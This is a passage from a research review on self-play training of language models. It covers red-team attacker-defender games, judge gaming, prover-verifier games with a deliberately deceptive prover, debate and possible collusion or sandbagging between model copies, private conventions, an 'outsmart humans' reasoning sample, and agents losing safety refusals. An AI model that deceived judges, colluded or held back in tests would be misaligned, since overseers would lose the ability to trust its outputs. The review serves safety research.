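As MAGIC's training went on, attacks on its own defender succeeded less often, at least partly because the attacker got worse. Wen and colleagues had interpreted the decline as the game settling into an equilibrium. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) later tested the attacker on four models it had not trained against. Its success rate was 43.9 percent halfway through training but 14.3 percent by step 300, compared with 33.5 percent for an untrained attacker.

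Yu and colleagues name two ways in which such a game goes wrong. The attacker may collapse onto a few strategies, and the defender may forget how to resist earlier attacks. They measure forgetting by replaying attacks that succeeded at step $t_0$ and comparing their success rate at a later step $t$:

$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big],$$

where $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ is the chance that attack $x$ draws an unsafe response at step $t$. A positive value means that the defender has become more vulnerable to old attacks.

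To keep attacks varied, DACE sorts them into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and rewards those that make the distribution across the 120 cells more even. It measures evenness by entropy, and the reward is the attack's entropy gain divided by the largest gain any single attack could bring. If a grid had only three cells, containing three, one and zero attacks, a new attack would earn 1 in the empty cell, 0.29 in the cell with one attack, and nothing in the cell with three. The reward is halved if the attack fails.

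To prevent forgetting, DACE keeps successful attacks and tests the defender on them again. It estimates the danger of each one from its successes $s$ and failures $f$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

A new attack enters with one success, so its estimate is 2/3. Before each round, its counts of successes and failures both shrink by a tenth, so old evidence matters less. If the defender resists the attack once in the next round, the estimate falls to 0.49, and DACE keeps the attack in case the refusal was luck. If the defender resists again in the following round, the estimate falls to 0.38 and DACE drops the attack. When choosing attacks to replay, DACE adds more randomness for those with less evidence, so it keeps checking the uncertain ones.

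DACE's attacker kept improving, with its success rate against the same four unfamiliar models rising from 63.5 percent at step 150 to 67.7 percent at step 300. It succeeded only 5.3 percent of the time against its own defender, which in this case reflects a strong defender rather than a weak attacker. Late in training, its attacks reached 88 percent of the grid's cells, compared with 46 percent for MAGIC's, but their entropy was only slightly higher (3.46 against 3.38, out of a possible 4.79), so most of the extra cells must have held few attacks.

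The defender also became more resistant to attacks from outside the game. The strongest of five attack programs succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 42.8 percent of cases, compared with 54.7 percent for MAGIC and 75.0 percent before training. Multi-turn attacks still succeeded for 79.1 percent of the harmful goals tested, counting a goal as a success if at least one of ten strategies worked. The game had covered only single requests, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces vulnerability to multi-turn attacks but does not eliminate it.

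### Classifiers that approve of the same answers

All these games rely on a model to judge both the player and its opponent. Zhou's audit of judges in mathematics showed that training can raise a judge's approval without making answers more correct. Liu and colleagues address this concern by training with one judge, Qwen3Guard, and testing with another, WildGuard. The share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak still fell from 86.4% to 44.1%. Liu and colleagues also used other judges for the outside attacks.

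These checks make it unlikely that the gains come only from fooling one classifier, but two classifiers built for the same purpose can share a weakness. Yu and colleagues provide figures that allow a comparison with a general-purpose judge. The table gives the percentage of plain HarmBench requests that drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for the two older methods come from the MAGIC paper.

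| Training | Qwen3Guard as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| MAGIC | 1.9 | 13.4 |
| DACE | 0.9 | 12.2 |

The two judges agree almost exactly about the original model but differ widely about the trained ones. MAGIC and DACE used Qwen3Guard as the judge during training, so their models may have learned to satisfy it. Self-RedTeam did not use Qwen3Guard but shows a similar gap, which suggests that the safety classifiers share a standard that GPT-4o does not. The tests also used different software, and differences in the requests or in how the models generated their answers could explain part of the gap. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the near-zero rates, because both judges produce the same order and Yu and colleagues report that DACE keeps its lead over MAGIC under two further judges.

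### Helpful and deceptive provers

Oversight games are meant to make the judge harder to fool. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned from labelled solutions to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. The provers then trained against the improved verifier, and the cycle repeated.

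The answer key decides which solutions count as correct, so the helpful prover cannot win just by persuading the verifier. The deceptive prover looks for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier then trains on them. Over training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. However, the helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, so training for clarity sacrificed some accuracy.

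Kirchner and colleagues tested the provers against people rather than copies of a model, asking human checkers to judge solutions under a time limit. As training progressed, the checkers became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the deceptive prover's. The first result suggests that writing for a small model also made the solutions easier for people to follow. The second is a safety concern because the same game produced a model that was better at misleading people. Developers can discard the deceptive prover, but the method also needs known answers, which are unavailable where oversight matters most.

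Later work applied adversarial games to critics, models that look for mistakes. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes SPC, a 2025 method that sets a generator against a critic so that the critic gets better at finding misleading steps in an argument. The paper's own method does the same for invented claims.

### A generator that invents and a detector that objects

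A language model that answers from a document may add claims that the document contradicts or doesn't support. Yang and colleagues train a detector to find such claims and a generator to write ones that are hard to find. Both start from the same base model but have separate parameters. The detector first learns from human-labelled examples. The generator then trains against a frozen detector, and the detector trains on the generator's output, mixed with faithful answers from the base model.

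The generator's reward follows Absolute Zero's rule for proposers, with the detector checking each response ten times. The generator receives 0.9 for a claim that the detector catches once in ten attempts and 0 for one that it never catches.

The generator soon found an easier way to win, which was to tell the truth. If it wrote a faithful answer and the detector wrongly objected once in ten attempts, this also earned 0.9. Worse, the training data labelled the faithful answer as invented, so the detector would have learned from false labels. Yang and colleagues added two checks, and a response must pass at least one to earn anything:

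- The known correct answer to the question is missing from the response.
- The response names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the document.

The generator then learned to refuse or to write something empty, which passes the first check without inventing anything. A penalty of −1 for such responses stopped this. To test the checks, Yang and colleagues inspected ten responses from each version by hand. Nine of the ten contained an invention when all the safeguards were in place, and none did without the two checks, although the reward was higher without them. Ten responses is a small sample, but a difference between nine and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

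The checks also miss some inventions. For example, a response that gives the correct answer but adds a false statement about people already named in the document fails both checks. The generator wins only with inventions that the checks can recognise, so it is not trained to produce the kinds they miss.

The table shows results on RAGTruth, a benchmark of human-labelled model responses. The F1 score combines the share of invented content that a detector found with the share of its objections that were correct. All the detectors except GPT-4o are based on Qwen2.5-7B.

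| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reasons first, fine-tuned on its own selected reasoning | 67.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on human labels | 70.1 |
| The same, with one round of self-play instead | 72.9 |
| After three rounds of self-play | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 74.5 |
| Answers directly, fine-tuned on human labels | 78.9 |
| The same, then one round of self-play | 80.5 |

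Self-play brought the small reasoning detector level with GPT-4o, but a detector of the same size trained directly on human labels did better than both. The 1.6 points that self-play added to this stronger detector are a fairer measure of the method's practical value. People labelled the detector's first examples and supplied the answers that the checks use, so Yang and colleagues' description of the system as improving without external supervision applies only to the explanations, which the model writes itself.

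The benchmark responses did not come from the trained generator, so the detector's skill carried over to text from other sources. A second test used a 4-billion-parameter model on 11 tasks from different fields. The model's average score rose from 82.5 percent to 83.8 percent after one round and 84.4 percent after two. FaithLens, a specialised detector that learned partly from a stronger model, scored 86.4 percent.

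For comparison, Yang and colleagues kept the generator frozen. The detector reached 83.3 percent after one round, nearly as high as with a learning generator, and then fell to 73.6 percent. They conclude that the detector needs an adapting generator to keep improving over several rounds. A frozen generator would explain a lack of further progress, but a drop of almost 10 points suggests that repeated training on its output also made the detector worse.

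### Debate between copies

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for questions without an answer key. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a human judge decides which copy was more truthful and useful, and each copy is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who cannot follow a whole argument may still be able to check the one step that the debaters dispute.

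"AI Safety via Debate" supports its case for debate with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. With a judge limited to quick checks, perfectly played debate could settle any question in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger than the one the judge could settle by reading a single argument. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge saw only six pixels chosen by the debaters, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. This shows that the game can work, but pixels can't mislead a judge the way words can.

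In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested trained debaters on questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, while the judge, a language model, had to rely on their arguments and quotations. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained consultants, which argue for an answer without an opponent, but the consultants' greater skill at persuasion did not make the judge more accurate.

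The contrast supports the idea that persuasion is more informative when an opponent replies. But a debater wins by convincing the judge, so being right helps only if the judge finds true arguments more convincing. The gain was also small, and it came from a task in which quoting a passage can often settle the dispute, whereas expert questions may have no such passage.

Debaters that are copies of the same model also tend to know and misunderstand the same things. If both believe a false claim, the debater who would benefit from exposing it may not think to question it. Arguing the opposite side helps with careless mistakes, because it gives a model a reason to look for errors it would often overlook, but it cannot supply knowledge that neither copy has. A debater from another model family, or a judge with access to independent evidence, could sometimes supply that knowledge.

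Collusion would require the copies to cooperate against the judge. Opposite payoffs discourage this, because no arrangement can raise both players' rewards in the same game. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which uses one model as both attacker and defender, gives this as a reason for its zero-sum reward. That reward is computed from an outside model's safety score of 1 to 5. The argument assumes that each player tries only to maximize its reward in the current game. Two copies that shared some other aim might each accept a loss to protect it, and their similarity could help them coordinate without communicating. A low rate of successful attacks would not show whether the attacker had failed or held back, which is another reason to test each player against outsiders, as Yu and colleagues did.

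A dishonest debater may beat an honest, well-informed one by breaking its case into so many steps that finding the faulty one is impractical. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One player breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to locate the error. The researchers prove that an honest player can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small errors in the estimates do not change the overall conclusion much. The proof concerns ideal players, and it is still unclear how often real arguments are this insensitive to small errors.

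## Drift away from human language, values and judgement

In self-play, a model earns reward for whatever works with or against its copy, so the copies can develop shared habits that people would not understand or accept. Their language may become unreadable, their safety behaviour may weaken, or they may succeed by a standard that people would reject. Each of these changes needs its own evidence, because a model that writes perfect English can still mislead a customer, and one that mixes two languages may be harmless.

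### Conventions that only copies share

In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium a player has learned. Suppose that $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are both equilibria, and $u$ is the first player's payoff. Neither player can gain by leaving either equilibrium, so

$$u(x_1, y_1) \ge u(x_2, y_1) \ge u(x_2, y_2) \ge u(x_1, y_2) \ge u(x_1, y_1).$$

The chain starts and ends with the same payoff, so all the payoffs in it are equal. A player who learned $x_1$ against a copy of itself can therefore play against a stranger who uses $y_2$ without losing any payoff.

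Games that require agreement don't have this property, as the example of drivers on different sides of the road showed. Two players who must agree on how to divide some books and hats could both call the books "hats" and the hats "books". If a program scores only the final division, they would do as well as players who use ordinary English, but either would fail with a partner who uses the words normally. A model trained on human text starts close to ordinary English, but self-play can move it away, and the copy it plays with changes in the same way.

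### Early negotiators and Diplomacy

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook ran into this problem with small neural networks. Their paper *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) used a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10. The players exchange messages, then separately state what they agreed, and both score zero if their statements conflict. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people, then practised negotiating to raise their scores.

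When both negotiators learned from this practice, their messages moved away from human language. Lewis and colleagues mention this only in passing, without examples. To prevent it, they froze one negotiator after the imitation stage and trained only the other. They also added one update on human dialogues after every four updates on practice games. With these precautions, the trained negotiator predicted human messages nearly as well as before, and most of the new sentences it wrote were fluent.

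Training against a frozen partner kept the language readable, but the resulting strategy did not suit people. The strongest version, which also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, reached a deal with its training partner in 94.4 percent of games and scored 8.3 points on average. With people, it reached a deal in only 57.2 percent of games and scored 4.6. The negotiator that only imitated people reached a deal with them in 76.5 percent of games. The strongest version tended to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked on the frozen partner but made people walk away.

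Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, poses the same difficulty. A player with unfamiliar conventions may find no allies, even if those conventions work well among copies of itself. The usual remedy is to use models trained on human data to keep the agent from drifting too far from human behavior, typically with a KL penalty. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites the Diplomacy agent that Meta's FAIR laboratory published in 2022 as an example.

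Both cases are old. The 2017 negotiation agents learned all their English from one set of dialogues, whereas a current language model has been trained on far more human text before self-play begins. It might therefore keep using ordinary English without such precautions.

### The same negotiation with a larger model

Liao and colleagues tested this by repeating the negotiation game with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Their main runs used no human dialogues and no frozen partner. In each of ten rounds, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average.

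They also varied the goal. If the items that the two players receive are worth $X$ and $Y$ points to them, the first player's reward is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, both players try to maximise their joint score. With $\lambda = 0$, each tries to maximise only its own score, as in the original game, where the players' interests conflict but both need to agree. With $\lambda = -1$, each tries to beat the other, and the game is zero-sum. The table gives the average scores before training and the highest average scores during training.

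| Goal | With a copy | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative ($\lambda = 1$) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Mixed ($\lambda = 0$) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Competitive ($\lambda = -1$) | Always 0 on average | Not scored, because about 95 percent of trial games ended without a deal |

Cooperative scores are higher because they count both players' points. When a model plays against a copy of itself, the best possible average score is 15 for the cooperative goal and 7.5 for the mixed one.

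The cooperative and mixed results are good evidence that self-play can help outside zero-sum games, but almost all of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules and complete a deal. Before training, copies of the model reached a valid deal in only 6.8 percent of games, partly because they invented items or broke the format. After ten rounds of training with the mixed goal, the model reached one in 96.4 percent of games with copies of itself and 76.5 percent of games with people. Among the games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not rise over the rounds, so the model had not learned to negotiate better with people.

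The model trained with the cooperative goal also showed signs of drift, as its scores with people peaked and then fell before the tenth round. By that round, it reached a deal in 91.0 percent of games with a copy of itself but 64.0 percent of games with a person. If a deal is worth at most 15 points on average, the earlier peak score of 11.6 required deals in at least 77 percent of games, so agreement with people had probably declined. The model's dialogues had become much longer, and some people did not read its messages in full.

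In another run, Liao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on games that GPT-4 had played with the mixed goal. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, the model's score with copies of itself barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6, but its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. A developer who tested the model only with its copy would have missed the decline. Two similar runs showed smaller declines, so chance may explain part of the drop.

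### Proposals that worked only between copies

In the competitive runs, the model developed a private convention. At the end of a game, each player is supposed to propose the items it will take, but the model learned to propose the items the other player should take.

Suppose there are three books, two hats and one ball. In the discussion, the players agree that the first player will take one book and both hats, and the second will take the other two books and the ball.

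| Who submits the proposals | First proposal (books, hats, ball) | Second proposal | Total | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players who follow the rules | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | Yes |
| Two trained copies | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 1 | Yes |
| A trained copy and a person | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 2 | No |

Two inverted proposals still add up to the right total, so the program accepts them. Inverting a proposal usually ruins the deal when the partner is a person or GPT-4. The messages can be in good English, so a readability check would not catch the problem.

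This happened in the zero-sum version, where self-play's theoretical guarantee holds but rules out very little. A player who claims every item can never score below zero, because either the proposals clash and both players get nothing, or the opponent has claimed nothing. Never reaching a deal is therefore consistent with equilibrium play.

The way Liao and colleagues chose training examples probably encouraged the convention. Few competitive games had a positive score, so they also kept zero-scoring games that ended in a valid deal. This rewarded the copies for agreeing, and two inverted proposals count as agreement. Liao and colleagues themselves blame the small number of successful games, which let a few bad examples have a large influence.

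They suggest several reasons why drift was limited with the other goals. Ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt fully to its copy. A better language model may also drift less easily, and a model trained on text by many people may behave more like a varied group of partners than like a single player. The experiment does not separate these explanations, though a longer run would test the first.

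Milder changes in language also occur in proposer-solver training. Zhao and colleagues show a solution from Absolute Zero, their method for coding puzzles, in which the model switches from English to Chinese mid-sentence. The Python check covers only the answer, so it doesn't penalise the switch. However, the Chinese phrase makes sense, and DeepSeek reported the same kind of mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without self-play.

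### Reasoning about outsmarting humans

The output from Absolute Zero that most resembles a change in values came from Llama-3.1-8B. At step 132 of training, the model wrote a plan for an extremely convoluted Python function whose output would be hard to predict. It wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend human oversight of such training.

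The paper reports several instances of worrying reasoning and says the model produced it "occasionally", but gives no rate. It also doesn't report how often the same model produced such reasoning before training, so the example cannot show that self-play caused it.

The model's instructions explain much of the passage's wording. The passage appears to come from the proposer role, though Zhao and colleagues don't say so. The proposer's prompt asks for a program that demands deep reasoning from a "test subject", calls the task an IQ test and lists difficulty as a criterion. The reward also favours puzzles that the solver usually gets wrong. A model told to stump a test subject may well write about outsmarting people, especially if it learned to write from text that includes science fiction.

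The passage shows that a program that checks only the puzzle will let through reasoning about defeating humans. If the puzzle was valid and hard enough, training would have reinforced that reasoning along with the code. The passage does not show that the model had a lasting goal of defeating humans, or that it would act on one outside the puzzle.

### Safety behaviour after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested behaviour instead of looking for alarming phrases. They compared Absolute Zero models of 7 and 14 billion parameters with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. On two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, every trained model gave safe responses less often than its starting model. The coding models also refused fewer requests for harmful programs.

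To see when this happened, Shao and colleagues repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually. They point out that this can happen even when the self-generated training data contains nothing openly harmful.

This measurement comes from self-play itself, but it doesn't establish that self-play caused the weakened safety. The study compares models before and after training, and the same amount of reinforcement learning on human-written coding problems might have had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened safety even though the users had no harmful intent.

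The result is also hard to interpret because the starting models were base models, with little or no training in refusing requests. A base model can count as safe because it rambles or misunderstands a harmful request. If training makes it better at following instructions, it may give more harmful answers without having lost any safety training. Repeating the test on a model that reliably refused harmful requests at the start would be more informative.

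A short round of safety training after self-play raised one 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, which was still below its level before self-play.

The same paper includes SEAgent, a computer-use agent that plans its own practice tasks around its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and stopped avoiding the sites. SEAgent started from a model that already had some of these safeguards, so its result is better evidence of lost safety behaviour than the Absolute Zero results, although its training is further from strict self-play.

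In the paper's most dramatic result, which does not concern self-play, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 99.4 percent of harmful requests at first and 54.4 percent after it had stored lessons from earlier tasks. Only the agent's memory had changed, not the model's parameters.

Self-play made models safer in Self-RedTeam because the reward measured safety. The reward in Absolute Zero was based only on puzzles, so nothing in training would have corrected a decline in safety.

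### Winning in ways that people would reject

A model can also do exactly what its reward measures and still behave in ways people would object to. Lewis and colleagues saw their negotiators pretend to want worthless items so they could give them up later. In one game, only the hats had value to the negotiator. It first asked for everything except the ball, then conceded the books and took both hats for a full 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the human players in the training data had generally been honest.

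People also bluff when they bargain, so some would accept this behaviour. Self-play doesn't always produce it, either. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check messages for lies about item values, impossible offers and broken agreements. The share of messages with such problems fell from 27 to 6 percent with the mixed goal and from 24 to 4 percent with the cooperative one. Many of the early problems were probably errors rather than attempts to deceive, and honest messages are useful when both sides lose without a deal.

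Training may reward deception more when an audience decides who wins. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had a model write two sales pitches for the same product, two campaign messages for the same candidate, or two social media posts about the same news story. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities and chose between the two texts. The paper then fine-tuned the writing model on the winning text and, in one version, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

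The experiment is a competition for approval rather than strict self-play. The same model wrote both texts, but neither was written in response to the other, and the audience was a separate, unchanging model. Keeping the preferred text for training is a form of rejection sampling. The experiment is still relevant to self-play methods in which a model judge picks the winner, because those methods can reward the same behaviour.

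The table gives the percentage of texts in which GPT-4o found each problem before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: false claims about the product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
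| Social media: encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates rose even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful, but most of the increases were small. The paper's headline figure of 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, while Llama's rate fell by more than a quarter.

The link between winning and deceiving is also weaker than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the figures come from different models, Llama for votes and Qwen for disinformation. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning sales pitches, the share of its pitches with false claims rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, yet it did no better against the original model. Fine-tuning may have made the model less careful even where carelessness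 brought no advantage.

People also preferred the trained model's writing, choosing Llama's new product descriptions over the old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). Fewer than 3 percent of the new descriptions contained false claims, so most of this preference must have had other causes. Still, the result shows that people can reward a model while it becomes slightly less honest.

Zhou's audit of self-judged training gives stronger evidence that approval can diverge from correctness. The deceptive prover in prover-verifier games was rewarded for misleading the verifier, so it is not an example of accidental drift.

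### What a KL penalty can prevent

The most common way to keep a model near human language is a KL penalty measured from a model trained on human text. If output $a$ earns reward $r(a)$, has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ under the human-trained model, and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the human-trained model uses an ordinary word 99 percent of the time and a code word 1 percent of the time. Its copy understands only the code word, so the code word earns a reward of 1 and the ordinary word earns 0. With a penalty of $\beta = 1$, the best policy uses the code word 2.7 percent of the time. This rises to 60 percent with $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6 percent with $\beta = 0.1$. A weak penalty such as DeepSeek's 0.001 would not prevent the switch to the code word in this example.

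The drawback is that the penalty can suppress good new ideas as well as private codes. With $\beta = 1$, it would hold back a better argument that people had seldom written just as strongly as a code. El and Zou cite research on models that misbehaved after fine-tuning on harmful examples, in which a KL penalty reduced the misbehaviour but also lowered performance.

A penalty for drifting from a reference model preserves only what that model already does. It can keep ordinary English and existing refusals, but it cannot add safety training that a base model never had. It could also preserve false beliefs or bad habits learned from human text.

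### A small share of human examples

Human examples can guide the choice of problems without restricting every word the model writes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025; a different Yu led DACE) adds such examples to R-Zero, in which one model writes questions and another answers them. The examples are a sample of either 1 or 5 percent (about 2,300 or 11,600) of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web.

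The proposer receives zero to five of these examples before writing a question. With none, it can explore freely, as in R-Zero. The solver trains on a mixture of human and self-made questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones. The table gives average scores in percent on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
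| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero with 1 percent of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Zero with 5 percent of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The first 1 percent of examples produced roughly half or more of the improvement over R-Zero. With 5 percent, the larger model slightly outperformed General-Reasoner, but the smaller one remained 3.6 points behind. SPICE, which takes its questions and answers from documents, did better on the smaller model without labelled examples, although its scores come from a different team's experiments.

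Yu and colleagues use "drift" to mean a model's tendency to reinforce its own errors and biases. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether human examples preserve readable language, refusals or honesty. The method also needs reference answers, and a small sample of human examples may pass on its gaps and mistakes. It is unclear whether the method rewards questions for resembling the human examples, because the paper describes such a reward but doesn't include it in the reward formula.

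### Human-written problems as targets

Developers can also let people set the goal and have the model create the intermediate steps. *GASP* (2026) does this for coding. It starts with "goalposts", which are real problems that a model could not solve after ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer writes an easier version of a goalpost, then a harder version of that easier problem, so that the problems gradually approach the goalpost's difficulty.

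On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, *GASP* improved pass@20 by 2.5 percent over self-play without goalposts. It also solved some goalposts that none of the methods it was compared with could solve. Since pass@20 allows 20 attempts at each problem, the gain could be smaller for a user who gets a single answer.

As in Self-Guided Self-Play, the targets keep the practice relevant to problems that people chose, but developers must collect hard problems and first run ordinary training to see which remain unsolved. The model is also less free to discover useful kinds of problem that nobody thought to include. Goalposts do not directly address safety, because a model can solve a human-written problem and still answer a harmful request.

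### Checking with people during training

Regular tests with people can reveal conventions that go unnoticed when copies of a model play each other. Liao and colleagues had paid workers play with the model after every other round, which revealed the late decline in the cooperative game. They invited 60 workers, collected 1,175 dialogues and paid each worker less than $40 on average, so the total pay was at most about $2,400. Even this cost led them to skip half the rounds, and testing expert work would cost far more than testing a game about books and hats.

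The task given to human evaluators matters as much as how often they are consulted. Having people play a game with the model tests whether it can cooperate with them. Asking them which sales pitch they prefer can reward a false claim unless they can check it against the facts. Safety needs its own tests, and Shao and colleagues showed that these can be run often when a trained classifier judges the results.

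For deployed systems that change themselves, Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent record of every change, a way to return to an earlier version, and human approval for high-impact actions. They present these measures as necessary but not sufficient. Returning to an earlier version helps only if someone notices the decline, and a gradual loss of safety is easy to miss while puzzle scores are still rising.

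## How much of the gain comes from self-play

A model's test scores can rise after self-play for at least five reasons other than what it learned from its opponent or proposer. Most of these explanations come from debates about ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but they also apply to self-play, which mostly uses the same models, tests and training step.

| Explanation | What it would mean | How to separate it from real learning |
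|---|---|---|
| Answer format | The model learned to put its answer where the grader looks | Mark the answers without regard to format |
| Weak baseline | The researchers tested the starting model with poor settings | Test both models many times with the best settings for each |
| Ability already present | The model could already solve the problems, but only some of the time | Give the starting model many attempts, or train it with random rewards |
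| Test data in pretraining | The model recalled answers it had read | Use problems written or generated after the model's release |
| More compute | Any method would have gained from that much training | Give ordinary reinforcement learning the same amount of computing |

### Starting scores that were too low

A better prompt can raise a score as much as training can. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 percent over Qwen's default prompt, without training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, made the base models do much worse. Most of the large gain that Qwen2.5-Math-7B then appeared to make from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the score it had without the template.

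Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with Qwen's own figures and with standardised tests. Many of the papers' starting scores were far too low, and some trained models scored below the untrained model when it was tested properly. One paper reported a starting score of about 49 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where standardised tests give about 64. Measured from the higher score, the reported gain of 21 points shrinks to about 6. However, better settings might also raise the trained model's score, so both models must be given the same test for a fair comparison.

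*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) separates gains in formatting from gains in reasoning by marking answers both strictly and leniently. In a short training run, most of the improvement came from formatting. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which better formatting can't easily explain. Many self-play runs last only a few hundred steps, so formatting could account for much of their gain.

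Chance can also produce an apparent gain. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, for *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because independent answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024 can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, a single run on such a test is nearly useless for comparing similar models. Changing the hardware also moved some scores by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

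When they retested published models this way, reinforcement learning had brought little or no significant gain to models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Base models gained more, but often still did worse than the developer's instruction-tuned versions. Absolute Zero fits this pattern, since the model it trained from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B only matched Qwen's instruction-tuned version.

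### Random rewards that raised scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the true answers. Rewarding incorrect answers also raised the score. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, however.

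On average, a random reward shouldn't push the model in any direction. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a word's probability. The limit is relative, so if it allows a 20 percent increase, a word with a probability of 50 percent can rise by 10 points, but a word with a probability of 1 percent can rise by only 0.2. Training may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, which for this Qwen model included reasoning in the style of computer code.

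Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested REINFORCE, the algorithm behind SPIRAL, and GRPO on a much simpler task, choosing between two actions with the same average reward. REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards the action that was initially more likely.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes that clipping explains the gains. It calculates that clipping's effect is too small to act as a useful learning signal, although clipping does make the model's answers less varied. In the paper's experiments, random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. The paper proposes instead that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck. This explains why random rewards might harm a strong model less than a weak one, but it explains less clearly why the strong model would improve.

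The natural control for a self-play experiment is to keep the games or problems and randomize the rewards. SPIRAL's experiments with fixed opponents come fairly close to this. The model practised the same game in the same format throughout, but its average score fell when it trained against two fixed opponents and rose when it played a copy of itself. So practice with the format alone can't explain SPIRAL's gain, though some of the gain may still reflect ability the model already had.

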